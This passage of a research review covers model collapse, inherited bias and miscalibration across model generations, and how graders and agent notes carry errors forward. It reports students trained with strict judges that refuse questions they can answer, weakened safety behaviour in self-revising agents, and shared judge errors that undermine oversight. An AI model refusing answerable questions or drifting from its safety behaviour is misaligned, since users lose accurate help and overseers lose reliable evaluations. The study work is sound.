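The calculations above assume that developers throw away all earlier data at each step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse isn't inevitable if developers keep earlier data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their proof that, for some simple models, error stays bounded when each generation trains on the original data plus all the output so far. Their experiments with language and image models supported this result.

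The reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. Suppose every batch is as large as the original data, and estimating a frequency from one batch has a variance of *v*. The second batch is half of the pool, so its noise adds *v*/4. The third is a third of the pool and adds *v*/9. The total is

*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *v* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64*v*,

however many generations follow. If each batch replaced the one before, the variance would at first grow by about *v* every generation. An event that appears in the original data also can't disappear from a pool that still contains them.

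But a permanent pool of original data also preserves that data's errors. If business news in the pool understates how often suppliers fail, every later model trained on it would learn a failure rate that is too low.

Part of the dispute is about what collapse means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists competing definitions that range from any increase in error to a catastrophic one. The most relevant definition here, sometimes called coverage collapse, is the loss of rare cases that appear in the real data.

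Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, examined what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They concluded that developers usually reuse some old data and add new web text, so the pure replacement that Shumailov and colleagues studied is unrealistic. The new web text contains output from many companies' models. Vu and colleagues found that training on one another's output can teach models things missing from their own data, but can also make them more alike. A lineage that has lost a rare event could therefore relearn it from another lineage's output. A shared error would be harder to notice because the models would agree.

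Recent papers examine how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that, in its model of the process, training remains stable if the ratio of human to generated data exceeds a threshold. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that any fixed share of fresh real data is enough, even if the developer can't tell which data are real. In its image experiment, the generator still improved on its initial quality when three-quarters of each new batch was model output, and got worse only when the whole batch was model output.

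More generated data always gave a worse model, though. With a quarter of each batch generated, the model's error score (lower is better) was 3 to 4 points worse than with real images alone. Discarding the generated images would have worsened the score by only about 0.6 points by the last round, so knowing which data are real is still useful.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) offers rules of thumb, such as limiting generated data to 10% for medical, legal or financial tasks and to 30–50% for models that follow instructions.

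A share of real data that protects overall quality may be too small to preserve a particular rare event. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 training cases in each generation are fresh and real. If a lineage has lost an event whose real probability is 0.1%, the event has about a 10% chance of reappearing in the training data each generation. It can come back, but most models in the meantime will assign it a probability of zero.

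### Does social bias grow over the generations?

Several experiments have followed social bias over repeated rounds. Bias grew in some, seemed to settle in one, and sometimes shrank. None of the experiments compared stated probabilities with outcomes, so they are evidence about miscalibration only by analogy.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each. They measured the gap between its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, in percentage points. In half the runs, each round continued from the previous round's weights, while in the others they reset the weights and carried over only the text.

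| Weights | Prompt for new biographies | Gap at start | Highest gap | Gap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Opening of a real biography | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Carried over | Three real examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Reset | Opening of a real biography | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Reset | Three real examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

When the researchers repeatedly trained a model on the human biographies instead, its gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2. This suggests that the generated text caused the increase. Resetting the weights didn't prevent it.

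The gap fell back in only one run, and that probably wasn't a recovery. By the fifth round, that model scored 24.6% on the four-option exam MMLU, about what guessing would get, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The gap may have shrunk only because the model had become worse at telling professions apart.

The paper's main claim is that bias grows before other abilities decline. The first round supports this, since the gap grew by 2 to 4 points in every run while exam scores fell by less than 2 points. The paper also cites improving perplexity, but it measured this on each round's own training text, which may just have become easier to predict. Exam scores also fell sharply in the human-only runs, so generated text wasn't the only cause of the later decline.

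*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gender bias that grew despite a share of real data that would be ample for preventing collapse. In each round, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of half real and half generated biographies. Over the rounds, the salaries it recommended rose for men and fell for women, and its accuracy at identifying professions eventually declined for both.

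In a single larger round with GPT-4o-mini, the same kind of mixture had the opposite effect, raising recommended salaries for women and lowering them for men. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to favour underrepresented groups in post-training, and that the generated data reinforced this preference.

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues argue that bias settles at a level typical of the model. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it 50 instructions, had it write five new ones from each, and repeated this for three generations. Their main measure of bias compares the meaning of each instruction with typical male and female examples. Their other measure detects stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations.

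| Initial bias | Meaning-based measure, start to end | Word-based measure, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

On the meaning-based measure, bias rose in the low-bias text and fell in the high-bias text. The paper puts the equilibrium at 0.11 to 0.13, but the high-bias text was still at 0.203 when the experiment ended. For the medium-bias text, the two measures show different directions of change.

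The researchers never retrained the model between generations, which may explain why bias seemed to level off. If the same model keeps rewriting its own text, the text should drift towards that model's tendencies and stay there. In the other experiments, training on the text also changed the model, so there was no fixed level for the bias to reach.

### Rare text and stated probabilities

In the simple model of repeated sampling, the share of cases in which a model writes "failed" is also the probability it gives to failure. In a language model, how often it writes about an event can differ from the probability it states. News reports describe plane crashes far more often than uneventful flights, but a model trained on them can still state that crashes are very rare, because some of the text gives the actual rate. Later generations might stop writing about crashes and still state the right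 rate, or keep writing about them and state the wrong one.

Which of these happens depends partly on the training data. If the company trains each new model on cases that end in "failed" or "survived", and uses the model's probability of the word "failed" as the forecast, the vanishing-event calculation applies directly and the forecast can drift to 0% over generations. If it trains each model on written forecasts instead, the figure "1%" appears next to nearly every supplier, so it will not disappear. Copying that figure for ten generations would preserve the fivefold error but not increase it.

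Unusual forecasts are more easily lost. Suppose the old model forecasts a 1% chance of failure for a certain type of supplier in 96% of its answers and 20% in the other 4%. Its average forecast is 1.76%, and suppose these suppliers do fail at that rate. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove every "20%" (treating each forecast as one token). The next model would learn to say 1% every time, which is little more than half the actual failure rate. Truncated sampling could therefore cause miscalibration by removing rare text, but this example is a calculation, not an experimental result.

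### Confidence over repeated rounds

Liangjie Huang, Dawei Li and colleagues studied calibration over repeated rounds in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Calibration in Self-Improving Large Language Models* (2025). They mostly had models criticize and revise their own answers, and found that expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise from round to round. The models' weights didn't change between those rounds, so the result shows that repetition can produce overconfidence, but not that one model passes it to the next.

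In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, repeating the process for five rounds. They tested it before and after on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model was 57.3% accurate, but its average confidence was already 96.3%, which left little room for it to rise. The researchers therefore worked out a correction that made the original model roughly calibrated, and applied the same correction to the later models.

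After five rounds, accuracy was almost unchanged at 56.7%, but corrected confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Training on one's own output doesn't have to cause this. If a model trains on unrestricted samples from its own probabilities *p*(*y*), the average push on its weights is

Σ *p*(*y*) × ∇ln *p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

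because the probabilities always add up to 1. (∇ stands for the change that results from a small change in the weights.) This is the counterpart of the rare event's unchanging average frequency. The standard procedure departed from this ideal by using top-p sampling at 0.95 and by training on each answer twice. Sumit and colleagues removed these departures separately and together:

| Procedure | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after round 5 (points) |
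|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% | +4.9 |
| No top-p limit | 85.6% | +2.6 |
| Each answer used once | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| Both changes | 100.3% | −7.3 |
| Standard, with half the answers replaced by reference answers | 131.3% | −19.0 |

With both changes, the model's answers stayed as varied as at the start, but its confidence on the multiple-choice test ended up too low. So preserving the variety of a model's output doesn't guarantee that its confidence stays calibrated. This result and the one with no top-p limit each come from a single run.

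Mixing in reference answers, the usual defence against collapse, changed the model's confidence the most. Without the correction, this improved calibration, reducing the original model's very large ECE by about seven points. The 19-point underconfidence appears only when a developer keeps applying the old correction to the new model. A company that adds real data to its training should recheck its recalibration after every generation.

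*ForTIFAI* (2025) tries to delay collapse by skipping tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, and reports that models can then tolerate over 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse begins. In Sumit and colleagues' test, this method also kept confidence within two points of accuracy. By contrast, training on only the half of the answers that the model was most confident about left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it almost exactly calibrated. This result comes from a single run, but many developers filter generated data, and a filter that favours confident answers could add overconfidence in every generation.

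## Can older models pass on flaws as graders or through written strategies?

An older model can pass on errors by grading a newer one or by leaving it written advice. Most of the evidence concerns refusals, wrong answers and bad rules, so it applies to miscalibration only by analogy. Searches found no experiment that gave a grader or a set of notes a wrong probability for a rare event and then measured a later model's forecasts. In the closest thing to a direct test, a model learned from its own majority answers and began to answer too often because it was overconfident.

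### A grader with the same wrong base rate

When a developer has no answer key, an older model can score a new model's answers using only what it learned in training. Such a grader can't catch an error that both models share, because it would have given the same wrong answer.

Take suppliers that fail 5% of the time. The new model forecasts 1% in nine answers out of ten and 5% in the tenth. The grader also puts the rate at 1%, so it accepts 95% of the 1% forecasts and only 20% of the 5% forecasts. If the company trains the new model on the accepted answers, each round changes the odds of a correct forecast as follows:

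new odds = old odds × 0.20/0.95.

The share of correct forecasts falls from 10% to 2.3% after one round and 0.5% after two. The same grader could also make a good student model worse. If the student initially gave the correct forecast of 5% in 90% of its answers, it would do so in only 8% of them after three rounds.

A grader with a different error might help. If it estimated the failure rate at 10% and gave higher scores to forecasts closer to that estimate, it would rank a 5% forecast above a 1% forecast and push the student towards the truth. So it matters whether the grader's errors match the student's, as well as how many errors it makes.

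### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Their measure is

similarity = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

*A* is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks among the options according to its probabilities. *C* is the agreement to expect from unrelated models of the same quality. With *k* options, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ as the average probabilities the models give to the right answer,

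*C* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

If both averages are 0.6 on four-option questions, *C* is 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 then gives a similarity of 0.32.

Nine models judged 39 others on 8,707 exam questions, deciding whether each written answer was right without seeing the official one. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects the judged models' accuracy, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

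The researchers also trained larger student models on labels from smaller supervisor models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). But the students didn't copy every mistake. They correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that their supervisors got wrong but that versions of the students trained on true labels got right.

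Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Confidence may explain some of this trend, because the similarity measure depends on it. Suppose two identical models each have a preferred answer that is right 60% of the time. If they assign that answer a probability of 60% and divide the rest equally among three others, their similarity is only 0.18. If they assign it 100%, their similarity is 1, even though their preferred answers haven't changed. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which tend to be overconfident. But Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation. They acknowledge that all these results are correlations.

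Newer judges fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. These estimates are based on only about 30 errors per model in 400 comparisons. Some of the overlap could also come from wrong reference labels, which good judges would all disagree with.

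Evidence is more mixed on whether current judges favour their own answers or those of their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher on average than other judges ranked the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that older open models gave their own family 6.7 points more support than other judges gave that family, apparently in large part because the text was more predictable to them. But *UXBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 strongly favoured GPT models, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked Claude models down.

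Detailed grading instructions may reduce judges' favouritism towards their own model family. No judge in *MA-Bench* (2026), which uses itemised checklists, favoured its own family by more than 0.03, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which supplies reference answers, detected no favouritism. But checklists don't always prevent it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 over-credited related models by a ratio of 11.9 on a coding test, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 for two Claude models.

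Graders can also favour models trained on text from the grader's related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found an average bias score of 19.3% when the model that wrote the training text descended from the grader and the instructions were the same, and 8.9% when the two only belonged to the same series. A model trained on its predecessor's answers might therefore get undeservedly high marks when that predecessor grades it.

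### Twelve verdicts that changed a whole category

These studies show that graders make shared errors, but most don't test whether models trained with those graders pick up the errors. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 reinforcement learning runs. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". They earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, nothing for one it rejected and half a point for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

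The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known, but still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

To check that the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand:

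| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | New former capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a more lenient grader, Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The students also generalized more sharply than their graders. One grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, but the Llama model trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A majority vote of five graders didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers.

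When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama students gave the right capital for 95% of the former states on which they had refused to answer. They had kept the knowledge but learned to respond as though they were unsure. This resembles underconfidence, although the researchers did not ask them for probabilities.

By contrast, when a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student learned it, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A grader that wrongly accepts one forecast may therefore do little harm. Errors about base rates are more worrying because a base rate applies to a whole class of cases. For example, a grader that rejects every forecast above 1% for small suppliers could teach the student a rule about all small suppliers.

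Yue and Vance also tried doing without a judge. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. On average this worked as well as a real answer key, and students refused only about a tenth of the former capitals. It worked less well for Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where the majority answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Training with a cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers. The trained model abstained on 12% of new questions, whereas applying the same cut-off to the untrained model's samples would have meant abstaining on 29%. Here a model's overconfidence did pass through grading into its successor's behaviour. Raising the cut-off to 27 restored the lost performance, but choosing that value required some questions with known answers.

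A judge's grades can pass on traits unrelated to the task. Kim and Choi (*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that a judge's favourite animal influenced students through scores alone in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge and student came from different model families. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, 2026) saw similar shifts when a judge only chose which of the student's answers to prefer.

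### How a written rule outlives its author

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes for later use. They may store full records of past tasks, or lessons and procedures drawn from them. *ReasoningBank* (2025), for example, describes a system that extracts strategies from an agent's successes and failures.

Notes about rare events are especially likely to be wrong because they often rest on few cases. Suppose an agent reviews 20 suppliers of a type that fails 5% of the time. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 failed, and the agent might then write "treat failure as negligible for this type". If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 82%.

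The company then replaces the agent's model but keeps the notes. The new model reads the rule, skips the usual financial check and writes "no concerns" in its report. After a hundred such reports, someone deletes the rule. The model later summarizes the reports into new advice, finds no concerns in any of them, and writes much the same rule again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a pattern they call error reproduction. In their records, rules that descended from apparently harmful rules were usually more likely to look harmful themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points in one of six settings. This doesn't prove inheritance, because they labelled a rule harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often, and some rules may have come up in harder tasks.

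### Errors in agents' memories

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when agents learn from their own past work. Three agents, mostly running on the now old GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path or classified attacks on a network. The researchers varied which completed tasks went into memory. These are the success rates:

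| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When a new task resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce similar output, whether or not the stored work was right. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers reran the driving test with correct output stored in place of the agent's own. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent stored everything or only what a language model approved.

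A weak grader also did harm when it chose which records to delete from an agent's memory. On network attacks, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model removed the records it judged unhelpful, but rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when deletions were based on the known answers. A grader's flaws can therefore end up in an agent's memory without any training.

Wang and colleagues tested agents that wrote advice for each task and either discarded it afterward or stored it for reuse. Discarding the advice worked better in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% and 92.7%. Some of the stored advice may have been sound but unsuited to later tasks, so these differences may not be due to errors alone.

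A smaller test did vary whether the advice was correct. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and incorrect procedures, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each set. It succeeded in 40% with the correct procedures, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with none. The difference between incorrect advice and no advice is one task, so the test is much stronger evidence that correct advice helps than that incorrect advice harms.

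Other work describes agents that acquire faults as they revise their own memories and tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports weakened safety behaviour, even in agents built on leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines agents that store and reuse their highly rated past work. In forecasting, an overconfident estimate of 1% might earn good ratings for years before the event happens and exposes the error.

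### Notes read by a different model

Written advice can pass between unrelated models. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), other models read notes that GPT-6 Astra had written while controlling a robot. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed tasks it had almost never managed. But GPT-6 Astra always closed the gripper fully around an object and never wrote this down, so the other models didn't pick up the habit.

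Miscalibration could behave the same way. Any model that reads a sentence giving a 1% failure rate can pick up that estimate, while the old model's unstated tendency to give low numbers may not transfer. The same stored text may also help one model and confuse another, as *Rosetta Memory* (2026) notes. *MemCollab* (2026) tries to remove model-specific bias by comparing different models' work on the same problems.

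### Finding and removing each kind of influence

A company can search its notes for a suspicious rule, have the model forecast the same suppliers with and without the rule, and compare both sets of forecasts with the failure records. If the rule makes the forecasts worse, the company can delete it without retraining the model. The company also has to find later rules and reports that the deleted rule influenced, which is much easier if each report lists the notes the model read.

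Deleting a grader after training doesn't remove its influence, which is already in the student's weights, so the grader should be inspected before training. Yue and Vance suggest having it score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counting rejections for each kind of question. The company could check whether the grader rejects accurate forecasts more often for some types of supplier.

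The damage may not show up in overall figures. Students of strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students whose grader rejected answers at random. But the judges' students concentrated their refusals in particular categories. The company should check its new model's forecasts separately for each type of supplier, since opposite errors can cancel out in the total.

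## How can an inherited flaw be told apart from a shared one?

The reliable way is to change the flaw in the older model and see whether the newer model changes too. Comparing finished models can show that they make similar errors, but those may come from common training text, from the test questions, or even from the way a researcher calculates the errors. A few experiments have come close to the right test for miscalibration. In one, students of less confident teachers became less confident when wrong, but the teachers had changed in other ways as well. (Below, the parent is the older model and the child is the newer one built with its help.)

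### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. For 71 models on a separate set of four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. These results concern wrong answers, so they apply to stated probabilities only by analogy.

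The researchers then estimated how agreement on wrong answers depends on what two models have in common:

| Pair of models | Ten-option set | Four-option set |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, no known link | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if they come from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Added if they have the same architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

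Descent could explain the effects of company and architecture, since many models in the larger set are fine-tuned versions of others. But two models can have the same architecture without sharing weights, and a company may use the same data for models it trains separately. Most of the agreement above chance also remains when two models share neither company nor architecture.

The effect of accuracy suggests common causes. Two accurate models with different makers and architectures almost certainly didn't start from the same weights, but both learned from much the same web pages and books. Accurate models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with one tempting wrong answer. If 60% of wrong answers to a ten-option question go to one option and 5% to each of the other eight, two models that err independently will agree 38% of the time when both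 are wrong (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²), nearly as often as the real models did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally attractive.

Descent could still play a part, because two companies may both have trained on a third company's output.

Occasionally two models agree so closely on wrong answers that shared training data isn't a likely explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the four-option questions and gave different answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Two Llama models known to be connected agreed less often, on 97% of their joint errors. Such a match suggests that two models are closely related, but it doesn't show how, or which came first.

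An error shared by a parent model and its child is stronger evidence of inheritance when the error is rare among unrelated models. Suppose both models give the company's suppliers a 1% chance of failing. If 80% of unrelated models give the same estimate, finding it in the child is at most 1.25 times as likely with inheritance as without it. If only 2% do, it could be up to 50 times as likely. The company should therefore put the same questions to some unrelated models before concluding that the child inherited the error.

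### Correcting for tempting answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting answers. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they took all the pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong and measured the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with

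expected share = *h* × *p*₁*p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates. The other 36 models supply *h*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The corrected score is

*κ* = (observed share − expected share)/(1 − expected share).

If both models are wrong 40% of the time and *h* is 0.4, the expected share is 0.10. An observed share of 0.19 then gives a *κ* of 0.10.

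The average *κ* was about 0.14, which could arise without a shared flaw. The formula accounts for tempting answers but not for differences in question difficulty. Suppose all the errors in the example fall on the harder half of the questions, where each model is wrong 80% of the time. Two models that err independently on those questions would have an observed share of 0.27 and a *κ* of 0.19.

The study's main result compares pairs of models, so this problem matters less there. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. After the researchers corrected for how often each character occurs, pairs that wrote more differently made fewer of the same errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after they controlled for accuracy and similarity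 of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. *κ* fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different.

The result depends on the correction for character frequencies, since without it the association went slightly the other way. The study also didn't examine whether the models descended from one another. Models may write alike because one came from the other or because their developers bought similar data. The measure could still help researchers choose a comparison model as unlike the parent as possible.

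### Two errors that subtract the same outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

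That conclusion doesn't follow, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict 1,000 fair coin flips. Each starts from 50% and adds random noise with a variance of 0.01 (typically 10 percentage points), independently of the other. They have no bias in common, or any bias at all. But when a coin lands heads, both have an error of around −0.5, and when it lands tails, both have an error of around +0.5. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and 0.25 to their covariance, so the correlation is

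0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

More generally, a forecast's error is its mistake about the probability plus the luck of the outcome. If *q* is the best probability anyone could give with the information available, then

correlation of errors = (*c* + *u*)/(*v* + *u*).

Here *u* is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from luck alone; *v* is the variance of each model's mistakes about *q*; and *c* is the covariance of the two models' mistakes and the only one of the three that reflects shared mistakes.

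In Spiro's data, the variance of a model's errors was about 0.16. If *u* was 0.125, the correlation would have been 0.77 even if the models' mistakes were independent. If *u* was 0.084, the Metaculus community's Brier score, the correlation between their mistakes was about 0.5. The community could follow the news, which the models' prompts didn't include, so *u* may well have been higher for the models. The correlation between their mistakes could therefore be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

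The correlation also doesn't detect the simplest kind of shared bias, since it wouldn't change if every model added 10 points to every forecast. The average errors are better evidence of such a bias. Claude's forecasts were 7 points too high on average, GPT-4o's 12 and Gemini's 14, so all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". The study doesn't show where this tendency came from.

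A third set of data, from Kim and colleagues, has a milder version of the same problem. In it, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Any mistake in the human rating affects both models' differences, which can raise the correlation.

Spiro also suggests that the models took their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on five topics (p = 0.053), and technology, which accounts for much of it, had only 16 questions in that period. The average errors of humans and models are also measured against largely the same outcomes, so a few surprising results could push both in the same direction. After ChatGPT's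 release the correlation was −0.28, but chance could easily produce a change that large.

It is still plausible that human writing is a common cause of the models' biases, as suggested earlier.

### Changing the parent and keeping everything else the same

A sound test starts with two parents that differ only in an implanted miscalibration. The pair suggested earlier for testing hidden signals in training data would do, with one parent stating the true frequencies of rare events and the other a fifth of them. The researchers then build a child from each parent. The same design works for all four routes:

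| Route | What the parent supplies | What must be the same for both children |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The starting weights | All further training |
| Outputs | The training text | Starting weights, prompts and amount of text |
| Grading | The scores | Starting weights, questions and training method |
| Notes | The file the child reads | Weights, tasks and the rest of the prompt |

A third child should come from an unrelated parent that is well calibrated on the same questions, to help show how much of the error would appear without the flawed parent.

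All the children then answer the same tail questions under the same prompt. The researchers should choose the questions before training, so that they can't pick the ones that give a striking result. Events with well-documented frequencies are best, since checking a 1% forecast against new outcomes takes thousands of cases. Known frequencies also avoid the flaw in Spiro's calculation, because the researchers can compare each forecast with the frequency instead of a single lucky or unlucky outcome.

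The difference to compute is

*D* = average over the questions of ln(*p*ₘ/*p*ₖ),

where *p*ₘ is the forecast of the miscalibrated parent's child and *p*ₖ is the forecast of the calibrated parent's child. If *D* is zero, the implanted flaw didn't pass on. If the children nevertheless both give 1% to events that happen 5% of the time, their error has some other cause.

Suppose the true frequency is 5%, the miscalibrated parent's child gives 2%, and the calibrated parent's child gives 4%. Then *D* is ln(2/4), or −0.69. The first child's total error is ln(2/5), or −0.92, so about three-quarters of it came from the implanted flaw. If the unrelated parent's child also gives 4%, the child's own pretraining is a likely source of the other quarter. If it gives 5%, the two related parents may have passed on something else they share.

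The whole procedure needs to be repeated with several random seeds, each giving its own value of *D*. With values of −0.90, −0.80, −0.65, −0.60 and −0.50, the average is −0.69 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to −0.49. The interval is calculated from the variation between seeds because even 10,000 questions put to one pair of children would test only one training run for each. In the earlier swaps of fine-tuning data, some biases changed direction from seed to seed, so a single pair could easily mislead.

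Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers used much of this design, but it measured choices rather than forecasts. An implanted flaw may also pass to a child model more or less easily than one that arose naturally. A company that wants to learn about its own models should therefore also correct the real parent's forecasts and train a second child on the corrected versions.

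### What a model's activations can add

Retraining is expensive, so it would help to detect a flaw by looking inside a finished model. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate whether a model's answer to a forecasting question would be right, and compared these estimates with the models' stated confidence.

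| Model | ECE, written | ECE, probe | Right answer ranked higher, written | Right answer ranked higher, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

The last two columns show how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one when the researchers paired them at random.

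The paper presents this as knowledge that the models have but don't express. For the Eternis model, that claim goes beyond the evidence. Its probe ranked answers no better than its written confidence did, even though the probe had been trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong and the written confidence had received no similar correction. When the researchers did correct a model's written confidence, in a separate mathematics test, its ECE was slightly better than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe still ranked answers better after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had revealed the probability.

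Comparing stated confidence with probe results in both parent and child could help locate a shared error. If both models write 95% but probes on both indicate 60%, the flaw may be in how they express confidence, which the child could have learned from the parent's text. But similar post-training could produce the same result.

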